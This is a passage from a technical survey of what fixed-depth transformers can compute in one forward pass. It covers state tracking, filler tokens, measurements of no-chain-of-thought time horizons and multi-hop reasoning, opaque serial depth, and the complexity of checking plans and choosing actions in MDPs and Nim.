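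Some networks used a variant of this method. In early layers, they counted the odd permutations to determine whether the total permutation was even or odd, and then they worked out the rest by combining stretches. For three objects, that count is the first half of the constant-depth method for the cardboard triangle, which counts flips and then adds up the turns with the right signs. The networks did not learn the second count, even though the two counts would have been enough. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of a fully constant-depth solution in any network. If the networks of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal behaved similarly, this would explain why they needed more layers even for a solvable group.

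The order of the training data alone could determine which method a network learned. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate up to about the training length, but accuracy dropped steeply on longer sequences. Networks that combined permutations without first computing the parity were usually more accurate on these longer sequences.

### Connectivity and misleading training data

Graph connectivity gives a clearer example of a network that has enough layers but learns the wrong method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate from its input instead of adding the two. It proves that L layers can find all connections in graphs where the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3ᴸ links. With nonnegative weights, no L-layer network of this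 kind can do so for every graph with longer paths.

The factor of three comes from each layer's ability to multiply three copies of its current table of which points reach which. If the table covers paths of up to three links, the next layer can join three such paths into one of up to nine. Unlike Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method, this method needs no blank tokens, but its vectors must grow with the number of points. In tests, trained two-layer networks were at least 99 percent accurate for points up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks for points up to 27 links apart. Neither was reliable at distances beyond its own limit.

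Ordinary two-layer transformers did less well. Ye and colleagues trained them on random graphs with 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when the graphs were two separate chains of 10 points, they got almost none completely right. Two layers should have been enough, since no path in these chains has more than nine links. Adding layers did not help.

Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. In random graphs, two points that both have many links are usually connected, so a network can often answer correctly by counting links. Training on graphs with paths too long for the network favors this shortcut, because the correct method fails on them. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the correct method.

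### Written steps compared with extra labels

Chain of thought gives a network more successive passes, but the written steps also give it more information during training, so experiments have to separate the two effects. In 2024, Li and colleagues did this by comparing three setups. In the first, the network learned only from final answers. In the second, it also had to output the intermediate results at the input positions, which provides the extra information without extra passes. In the third, it wrote the intermediate results as a chain of thought.

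The experiments used fresh data at every training step and varied the number of layers on four tasks. Under standard conjectures, two of the tasks are hard for fixed-depth transformers: composing permutations of five objects and evaluating a circuit described in the input. The third, repeated squaring modulo a prime, is related to a problem that cryptographers believe parallel computation cannot speed up much. The fourth, addition modulo 7, is in TC0.

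On the three harder tasks, written steps helped far more than extra labels, especially in networks with few layers. On the task with five objects, accuracy without written steps was usually about 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. For addition modulo 7, shallow networks with extra labels did well at moderate lengths, and written steps helped mainly on long inputs. The theory predicts this pattern. However, to save time, Li and colleagues gave the network the correct chain up to each point and tested whether it could predict every next token, instead of having it write the whole chain itself.

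The 20 percent figure probably overstates the effect of the limit alone. The best networks in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, with up to 16 layers, succeeded on the same kind of task without written steps. Li and colleagues also spelled out each permutation in seven tokens, so their networks had to assemble it before combining it with others.

### The amount of data that training needs

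A network may be able to learn a task but need more data than is practical. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data networks needed to learn addition with a fixed modulus, a task within TC0, using more than 200,000 training runs. For each setup, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The table gives their results for parity, on strings from two bits up to the stated maximum. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

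| Network and training signal | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Transformer, running parity given at each bit | 27 | 313 | About 2,000 |
| Transformer, running parity written after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |

The gap between the two kinds of intermediate result was much larger for addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers. The transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the running totals after the input, and about two million when it had to give each total at the matching input position. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that writing out the steps helps beyond the information they provide.

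These results also limit what we can conclude from the failure of Altabaa and colleagues to teach parity to a smaller transformer. When every string had ten bits, 364 examples were enough for at least one of the 15 runs to succeed. Whether a transformer can learn parity therefore depends on its size, the training signal and the number of attempts.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each input length. In the most extreme case, addition modulo 5 with written steps, one transformer trained on all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate transformers for each length needed in total. An LSTM has to update its state at every step, so what it learns from short inputs also applies to long ones. The LSTM lost this advantage when it had to write out all the running totals after reading the input, because it then had to store the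 whole input in its state.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Experiments with blank tokens test a different prediction, because these tokens give a transformer more room for parallel computation but no more successive steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. The strings 125, 340 and 645 do, because the digits in each place add up to 10.

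A transformer can use one dot for each pair of strings. The dot's vector stores the sum of the pair, and the next layer checks whether a third string completes it. The final position then checks whether any dot found a match. With lists of 6 strings, the network learned the task with or without dots. With 12 strings, it reached 100 percent accuracy with dots and 66 percent without them, which was close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as many passes through the data. To confirm that the dots contributed to the computation, the researchers froze most of a trained network and retrained its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent with about 60 percent of them.

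In a second task, the network counted pairs that add up to zero, but the rule for decoding the strings came only at the end of the input. The filler was the input repeated, with dots in between. Accuracy was 78.7 percent without filler, 93.6 percent with it, and 95.1 percent with a written chain of thought. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63 percent.

The networks struggled to learn to use the dots. Networks trained on 3SUM with dots alone reached about 71 percent accuracy on lists of 14 strings, no better than answering immediately. They succeeded only when half the training examples replaced the dots with the sums of all pairs, which can be computed in parallel. When those examples instead contained steps that depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to use the dots.

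The gap at 12 strings is evidence that dots make the task easier to learn. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion Pfau and colleagues drew, that dots let transformers express more functions within TC0. Their paper mentions other researchers' rough calculation that even a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 strings. Pfau and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic because it ignores the difficulty of training, but that objection is about learnability. The commercial models of 2023 did not benefit from filler tokens on common benchmarks, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains for newer open-weight models.

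### Trained networks with recurrence

Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 add recurrence to transformers and test them on the same state-tracking tasks. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) compares two-layer transformers of about two million parameters, with and without a connection that feeds a vector from each token into the processing of the next. With this feedback and token-by-token training, the network solved the S5 task at every length in the training range. Token-by-token training is slow, but when a teacher network without recurrence guided the training instead, the network failed at lengths beyond that range.

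*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a model that processes the input in parallel in its lower layers and one token at a time in its upper layers. It was tested on swaps of five objects, in sequences eight times as long as those in training. Its accuracy was 97 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for an ordinary transformer. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens is faster, but it cut accuracy on 64 swaps from 100 to 20 percent. Accuracy on the parity of 64 bits stayed at 99 percent. Unlike the parity of four bits, which can be found by counting, the result of four swaps depends on their order.

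Recurrence extends the input lengths a network can handle, but not indefinitely. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), recurrent models handled much longer sequences than those in training if the operations and positions were represented suitably, while larger fixed-depth transformers gained little. Letting the number of repetitions grow with the input helped further, but accuracy still fell nearly to chance on even longer sequences. Because the number of successive steps grew with the input in these tests, fixed depth cannot explain the remaining errors.

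## What deployed models can do without writing out their reasoning

The theorems on fixed depth are about inputs that keep growing, but every deployed model has a maximum input length. Strictly speaking, the theorems therefore rule out nothing a deployed model has to do, since some network could answer every question of bounded length from a lookup table. That table soon becomes too large to build, so in practice, whether a model can do a task in one forward pass depends on how many successive steps the task takes at realistic lengths and whether the model has enough layers for them.

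### What fits into a hundred layers

Combining a million permutations of five objects in pairs takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses four layers per round plus five more, for a total of 85. If each permutation is one token, a model with about a hundred layers is therefore deep enough to solve the S5 word problem for any input that fits in a million-token context window. Trained networks may need about as many layers. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line to networks of 6 to 24 layers, and it gives 80 layers for a million permutations, although that is far outside the range they measured.

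A model with enough layers can still be limited by its context window. One method for graph connectivity needs few layers but n³ blank tokens for a graph of n points. The graph and the blank tokens must both fit in the window, so with a million tokens the method can handle just under 100 points.

Some tasks need far fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Suppose a prompt contains a table of 10,000 entries, each naming another entry, and asks where entry 1 leads after 5,000 jumps. A person would make the jumps one by one. A network could instead double the number of jumps in each round, as it can for paths through a graph, and reach 5,000 in 13 rounds.

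This trick fails when the table of jumps is too large to write down. SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a 256-bit fingerprint, runs through 64 successive rounds of mixing. A table of jumps for repeatedly applying it to its own output would need 2²⁵⁶ entries. Applying it 5,000 times takes 320,000 rounds, and nobody knows a way to skip any of them. Sheffield and colleagues count at most 17,000 elementary steps in a forward pass of any open-weight model that reasons in text. Even if each round took only one such step, 300 repetitions of SHA-256 would be too many for one forward pass.

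The bounded-input objection therefore holds for some tasks that the theory excludes as inputs grow without bound, such as tracking five objects. It does not hold for long chains of steps if, as is believed, they have no shortcut.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can run without passing through readable text. To find it, they treat everything from the prompt to the final answer as one large circuit, mark the readable points, and look for the longest path between two of them with no other readable point along it. In an ordinary transformer, every generated token is a readable point, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass on a text of that length.

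The measure is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds calculated from the model's own operations. At maximum input length, the bound is 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B, 8,754 for the version with 12 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion and 4,490 for 1 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the bound grows by a factor of only 2.6 while the number of parameters grows by a factor of 27.

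Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds in seconds but overestimates them by about 28 percent. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its many feed-forward blocks for each token. The program gave a bound of 4,096 steps for a model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, which also contributed to the difference.

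Sheffield and colleagues use a more permissive count, in which any function of two 32-bit numbers is one step. Their worked example is the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers:

- In 22 of the layers, each position attends to at most 512 tokens. Attention takes 45 steps and the feed-forward part 28, for a total of 73.
- In the other four, attention covers the whole input of 32,768 tokens, which adds 6 steps per layer, for a total of 79.
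- Choosing the output token takes another 32 steps.

The sum is 22·73 + 4·79 + 32 = 1,954 steps, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

A high step count doesn't necessarily mean that a model does much hidden reasoning. In the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw that their measure counts these steps. They are more concerned about Kimi K3, whose extra depth comes from recurrent DeltaNet-type layers.

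Changes of architecture can have far larger effects. If a model the size of the smallest Gemma fed 1,000 vectors back into itself before answering, its depth would be about two million steps, more than a hundred times that of the deepest open-weight model that reasons in text. Repeating all the layers four times per token would only quadruple the depth. Diffusion models count as shallow if they pass only text from one round to the next, which excludes Google's DiffusionGemma because it also passes vectors. If a model can store vectors in a permanent memory and build on them in later conversations, its depth has no bound in terms of its layers, width and input length.

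All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues use a lenient version of the second, which counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-made material and its developers did not then give them a different kind of meaning. Reasoning that becomes garbled during later training still passes. This version lets researchers calculate the depth before training starts, but a model with low depth can still write reasoning that nobody understands.

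### Mathematics problems answered at once

We can learn little from an upper bound on depth about how well a model uses the steps it has, so researchers measure this by making models answer without writing out any reasoning.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, did this with fairly easy competition problems ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). He had Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, a selective contest for American high school students. He then fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each length and found the length at which the model was right half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. Opus 4.5's own horizon was 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every nine months across model generations.

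Opus 4.5 correctly answered one of the problems rated at three to four minutes, which asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The calculation is short for anyone who sees the method. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. The model failed on another problem of similar length, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11.

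A correct answer might come from memory instead of calculation. On older, well-known competitions, Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 percent of the problems without writing out its reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorization and chose more obscure sources. On his own set of 907 problems, the success rate fell smoothly as difficulty rose. He still thinks most of these problems were in the training data, but usually without the answer next to them.

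In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reported results for OpenAI's newest model on 37 benchmarks. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token. The other six require longer outputs, such as programs, which take many forward passes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the single-token benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
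| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind colored grids) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 |

The improvement is clear but hard to convert into a time horizon. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite has too few problems hard enough to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit gives 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that has a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would solve none of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

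A commenter objected that the upper end of the interval comes from the made-up zeros, and that Astra might well solve half the problems that take two to four hours. The estimate could also be lower, since leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's score hardly varied gives about 9 minutes, and the median among the 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon of their own is only 2 to 3 minutes.

For competition mathematics alone, which leaves out the imaginary benchmarks, the figure is 15 minutes from the direct fit, or a median of 24 minutes when the questions are resampled. The problems appear to come from Greenblatt's collection, and extending his trend to September 2026 gives only about 7 minutes. Astra is well ahead of that trend in mathematics, unless it has seen more of the answers.

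None of these horizons can be converted into a number of serial steps, because a person may spend 15 minutes checking cases one by one that a network can check in parallel. This may be why the results differ so much between tasks. Astra's horizon for KenKen puzzles, where each deduction often depends on the last, is around half a minute or less. But a chain of ten look-ups should be easy for a large model, because at one look-up per layer it takes only about eleven layers.

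### Filler text and repeated questions

In the experiments with dots, small transformers had to be trained to use blank tokens, and the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from them. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that many later models benefit without special training. He gave each model ten solved examples, then a problem followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and required an immediate answer. Opus 4.5 solved 51 percent of competition problems this way and 45 percent without the numbers. Rows of dots or meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

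Stating the problem five times instead of once had the same effect. The gain was larger for arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, where stating the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, while GPT-4.1 showed none. Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53 to 68 percent on arithmetic when the problem was repeated, but dropped to 32 percent with filler numbers.

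Astra benefits more from filler than Opus 4.5 did. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, counting to 500 raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points in competition mathematics, from a baseline of 77, and by about 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Filler sometimes hurt performance, as when counting to 10 lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers.

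Filler adds no layers, so these gains must come from more room for parallel work. This makes sense for arithmetic, because a model can evaluate separate brackets at the same time and needs somewhere to store the results. Greenblatt notes that his data are compatible with filler helping only with arithmetic, even in word problems. Repeating the problem could also help because a decoder processes each word using only the text up to that point, so every word in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. But meaningless filler helped the strongest Anthropic models about as much as repetition did, so this advantage cannot be essential.

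Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens the time horizon by a factor of only about 1.3, for models capable enough to use the repeats. Moving to a newer model lengthens it much more.

### Chains of facts

Questions that link several facts test successive steps more clearly, because the first fact determines which one the model has to find next. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained GPT-4o and a small Llama model on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorized the combined answers. The models combined two facts correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but when they had to answer immediately, they succeeded only if the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

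Newer models do better with facts about the real world. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), also by Greenblatt, tests models on questions that combine several facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-fact questions and 34 percent of the three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent correctly and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't improve with every release.

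*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) tests Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions, putting each question to each model at least 20 times. Subramani wrote new questions because he suspected, when the first estimates for Astra came out, that OpenAI had trained it on the test problems. Four of the questions have the same answer but different starting points. The shortest starts from Belgrade and requires the model to recall the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three describe Belgrade indirectly, as the farthest-downstream capital on a certain river.

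| What the question gives | Look-ups needed | Astra, percent correct | Sol, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birth city, which is Ulm | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates from all 24 questions that Astra's limit is roughly four to five facts, if some are rather obscure, and Sol's is two to three. The new questions make memorized answers unlikely, but a model may still skip a step, for example by associating the Danube directly with Belgrade. Asking the same question 50 times shows only how reliably the model answers that question. The informal test is therefore better evidence of a large difference between the two models than of an exact number of steps.

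Four or five facts is a small number for a model with dozens of layers. The limit may arise because models store facts in particular layers. If a model retrieves the first fact only at layer 30, and the second fact, which depends on the first, is stored at layer 20, the model can no longer look it up. A looped transformer could, because it runs through the same layers again. Subramani suggests that looping could explain Astra's results even if its total depth is not much greater than earlier models'.

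### What is known about Astra's architecture

It is uncertain whether Astra loops at all. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses repeated layers (recurrent depth), according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, considers the report unconfirmed. He adds that repeated layers increase hidden computation in the same way ordinary layers do, so a larger model without loops could have the same effect.

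OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, which still leaves room for a large increase. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the company's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's count, which shows that Astra generated no reasoning tokens in these tests. Subramani finds the count believable because Astra got the hardest questions wrong, and a model generating hidden reasoning tokens would be less likely to do so.

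Increasing depth can explain only a small part of the progress before Astra. A horizon that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of about 2.5 per year. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from open-weight models and the growth of training compute that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by a factor of 1.22 per year. If closed models followed a similar path, most of the gain came from using a nearly constant number of steps better, for example by recalling facts in earlier layers or doing more work in parallel.

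Such gains are consistent with the theorems, which do not limit how well a fixed-depth network can do on short problems. The theorems would also apply to a looped Astra, even if the number of loops varied between inputs, because a maximum depth of twice GPT-4's would keep the computation within TC0.

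## Whether any goal requires computation outside the limits

A system that pursues a goal has to represent what counts as success. It often has to judge whether a situation meets that criterion, and it has to choose actions that serve the goal. These three tasks can require very different amounts of computation.

Suppose the goal is to find a text whose SHA-256 hash, after 5,000 repetitions of the function, starts with 20 zero bits. One sentence is enough to represent this criterion, but judging a candidate takes far more successive steps than a forward pass allows. Finding a text that works takes about a million tries, since each candidate has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, though many computers can share the work. In chess, a few simultaneous tests can show whether a position is checkmate, but perfect play on larger and larger boards takes exponential time, so even polynomially many generated tokens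 would not be enough.

Representing a criterion mainly requires memory rather than depth. A network can store a description in its weights, or read one in its prompt, without being able to apply it in one pass. Limited memory rules out most conceivable goals, because nearly all ways of approving or rejecting 200-bit situations have descriptions too long to write down. But the goals people state have short descriptions. A stored description is a goal only if it affects what the system does, which requires some judging or choosing.

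### Plans whose actions have fixed effects

Judging a plan means checking that each action is possible when it is taken and that the goal holds at the end. In STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems, each action lists the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. In the plan "pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key", unlocking requires having the key. This step is possible because the last earlier action to affect that fact was picking up the key. The door ends up unlocked because the last action to affect the lock was unlocking it.

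Once an action affects a fact, what happened to that fact earlier makes no difference. A circuit can therefore check a plan of any length in constant depth. For each requirement of each action, it checks that an earlier action made the fact true and no action in between affected it, or that the fact was true in the starting state and no earlier action affected it. The circuit can do all these checks at once with AND, OR and NOT gates, so the problem is in AC0.

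Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, designed a one-layer transformer on this principle, with one attention head per fact. It uses stick-breaking attention instead of softmax. If s(i, j) is the score of action j for action i, between 0 and 1, the weight on j is

s(i, j) · (1 − s(i, j+1)) · … · (1 − s(i, i−1))

A later action with a score of 1 therefore reduces the weights of all earlier ones to zero, and each head finds the last action that affected its fact. This design was hard to train. A standard transformer with stick-breaking attention learned more easily and handled long action sequences, while standard transformers without it did not.

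Sarrof, Du and colleagues found a similar weakness in softmax transformers in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026). They trained networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In one task, actions put balls of some color into a bag or removed all balls of that color. When actions could be redundant, such as removing a color that wasn't there, the network had to find the last relevant action, and its accuracy fell as plans got longer. When every action had to change something, accuracy stayed high. In that case a network can count additions and removals, which softmax attention does well.

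Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealized learning procedure, transformers can learn to check plans of this simpler kind at any length. Such plans are common, since for about 70 percent of the domains in the learning track of a 2023 planning competition, the problem generators produce only problems in which every effect changes something.

### Conditional effects as logic gates

Some planning formats allow an action's effect to depend on the current state. For example, a plan might have three such actions, where p and r start true, u, v and w start false, and the goal is to make w true.

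| Action | If q is false at the start | If q is true at the start |
|---|---|---|
| If p and q are true, make u true | u stays false | u becomes true |
| If u is false, make v true | v becomes true | v stays false |
| If v and r are true, make w true | w becomes true | w stays false |

The plan works only if q is false. In both columns, the third action is the last one that could affect w, so identifying it doesn't show whether the plan works. That action's effect depends on v, which depends on u, which depends on p and q.

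The three actions here work as logic gates that compute AND, NOT, and AND, in that order. This method turns any Boolean circuit into a plan, with one action and one new fact per gate, and the plan succeeds exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Checking plans with conditional effects is therefore as hard as the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. No log-precision transformer can check such plans of every length in one pass unless TC0 equals P.

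This argument works only if the number of facts grows with the length of the plan. If the number is fixed, checking a plan amounts to running a finite automaton whose states are the possible combinations of facts. That can still be too hard for one forward pass. Three facts have eight combinations, five of which can represent the possible positions of one object in the S5 word problem, so checking the plan can be NC1-complete.

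Sarrof and colleagues' experiments on conditional effects involve a much easier problem. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches that light and its neighbors on or off. Whether a light ends up on depends only on its starting state and on whether the number of presses that affect it is odd or even. This is parity, which is in TC0. The trained transformers did no better than chance even though the grid never grew, so the failure was one of learning.

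The same game became easy when the researchers used a separate action for each possible state of the affected lights before a press. Pressing a corner light affects that light and its two neighbors, so it became 2³ = 8 different actions. The action names then record the state of the lights, so the last press that affected a light is enough to work out whether it is on. Chess notation that names the moving piece simplifies tracking in the same way.

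### Criteria built in layers

A criterion can be hard to judge even when there is no plan to follow. A teacher might count a topic as mastered if a student has mastered most of its prerequisites, which have prerequisites of their own. With three prerequisites per topic and six levels of prerequisites, the answer depends on 3⁶ = 729 basic skills.

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies the task of judging whether a student has mastered a topic based on which prerequisites they have mastered. A topic counts as mastered if at least two of its three prerequisites are. If one prerequisite is known to be missing, the topic acts as an AND gate on the other two, and if one is known to be mastered, it acts as an OR gate. Trees of such topics can therefore encode Boolean formulas, so judging them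 in constant depth is impossible if TC0 differs from NC1.

The experiment compared four-layer transformers trained on trees of different sizes with a small network that received only the fraction of basic skills a student had mastered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Basic skills | Transformer | Network given only the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| 81 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
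| 243 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| 729 | 68.4 | 68.3 |

The close match suggests that the transformers had learned to use the fraction and ignore the arrangement of the tree. With 27 or 81 skills, extra training signals about the intermediate topics brought accuracy close to 100 percent, so depth was not the obstacle. Training on the final verdict alone had produced a simpler criterion that agreed with the intended one most of the time.

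### Choosing in a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of choosing actions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step, which can be negative. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected total reward.

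*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding an optimal policy is P-complete when the input lists every state and transition. This holds whether the goal is to maximize total reward over a finite number of steps, discounted reward over an infinite number, or average reward per step. Unless TC0 equals P, a fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot always find an optimal policy from such a description in one pass.

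One can see the difficulty by turning a Boolean circuit into a decision process with one state per gate. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the two inputs to move to. At an AND gate, it moves to one of the two at random, with equal probability. It continues until it reaches an input bit, where it loses one point if the bit is 0. The agent can avoid all risk of losing a point exactly when the circuit outputs 1, because an AND gate is safe only if both its inputs are, and an OR gate is safe if at least one is.

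This depends on actions having uncertain outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when every action's outcome is certain, highly parallel algorithms can find the best policy very quickly. Path doubling illustrates the idea, since the best eight-step route consists of two four-step routes, each the best between its own endpoints.

The theorem applies when the decision process is part of the input. If a network is instead trained in a single fixed environment, training can compute the policy in advance and store it in the weights. But this may not be enough when the agent sees only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding an optimal policy is then PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. They also showed that, most likely, no agent with polynomial time and memory can carry out an optimal policy in general, however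 much computation went into preparing it. If so, neither training nor a long chain of thought makes optimal choice possible in general.

*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) shows that other versions are complete for an even wider range of classes, from nondeterministic logarithmic memory to exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and how the input represents the process. Judging is also easier than choosing in propositional STRIPS planning. Checking a plan takes constant depth, but deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

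### When even a nearly optimal choice is serial

The circuit example shows only that perfect choices are hard. If the path to a 0 runs through ten AND gates, the agent may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, so a wrong choice makes very little difference on average. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) constructed decision problems in which approximate choices are hard too.

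The agent sees a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, the circuit's input, and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. It first picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and can then pick more gates from whichever it chose. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it gets no reward. The best first choice therefore depends on whether any gate deeper than k in the circuit outputs 1.

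An agent that always gets at least half the best possible reward must pick a circuit whose deepest 1 is at level 100 over a chain of 32 gates, because 32 is less than half of 100. It must pick a chain of 256 gates over the same circuit, because 100 is less than half of 256. Offering the agent separate choices, made in parallel, between the circuit and chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would therefore reveal the depth of the deepest 1 to within a constant factor. But Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that computing even this rough estimate is P-complete.

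So if P is larger than NC, then for any fixed share of the best reward, such as 1 percent, every highly parallel method of choosing actions gets less than that share in some of these problems. This includes fixed-depth transformers and transformers that repeat their layers (log n)ᵏ times. The outcomes of actions in these problems are certain, but the fast algorithms for such cases need a list of all states. Here the states are sets of chosen gates, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

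The result covers only the worst case. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that a parallel method may work in most cases that occur in practice, and that a slow, serial training process might discover a good policy and compress it into a faster one. They cite experiments on controlling a simulated humanoid as evidence that depth matters in practice. A network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. The theorem doesn't directly predict this, because it concerns inputs that grow without bound. The deeper network may also have been easier to train.

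### Nim

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Representing this goal and judging whether a player has reached it are trivial, but choosing a winning move requires computing parity.

A player can find a winning move in Nim by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move can win exactly when some column has an odd number of ones, by making every column's count even. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, so the columns contain two, two and three ones, and removing one object from any heap makes all the counts even. Threshold circuits can compute the parity of every column and find a suitable heap in constant depth, so playing Nim perfectly is in TC0.

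Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, nevertheless found that Nim is hard to learn with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by playing against itself. Their network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used both to choose a move. After training the network, they tested whether it could recognize winning positions.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions judged correctly, percent |
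|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90 |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60 |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's suggested moves were hardly better than random. Searching didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave a 97.4 percent probability to taking eight, and four million simulated continuations did not correct the mistake.

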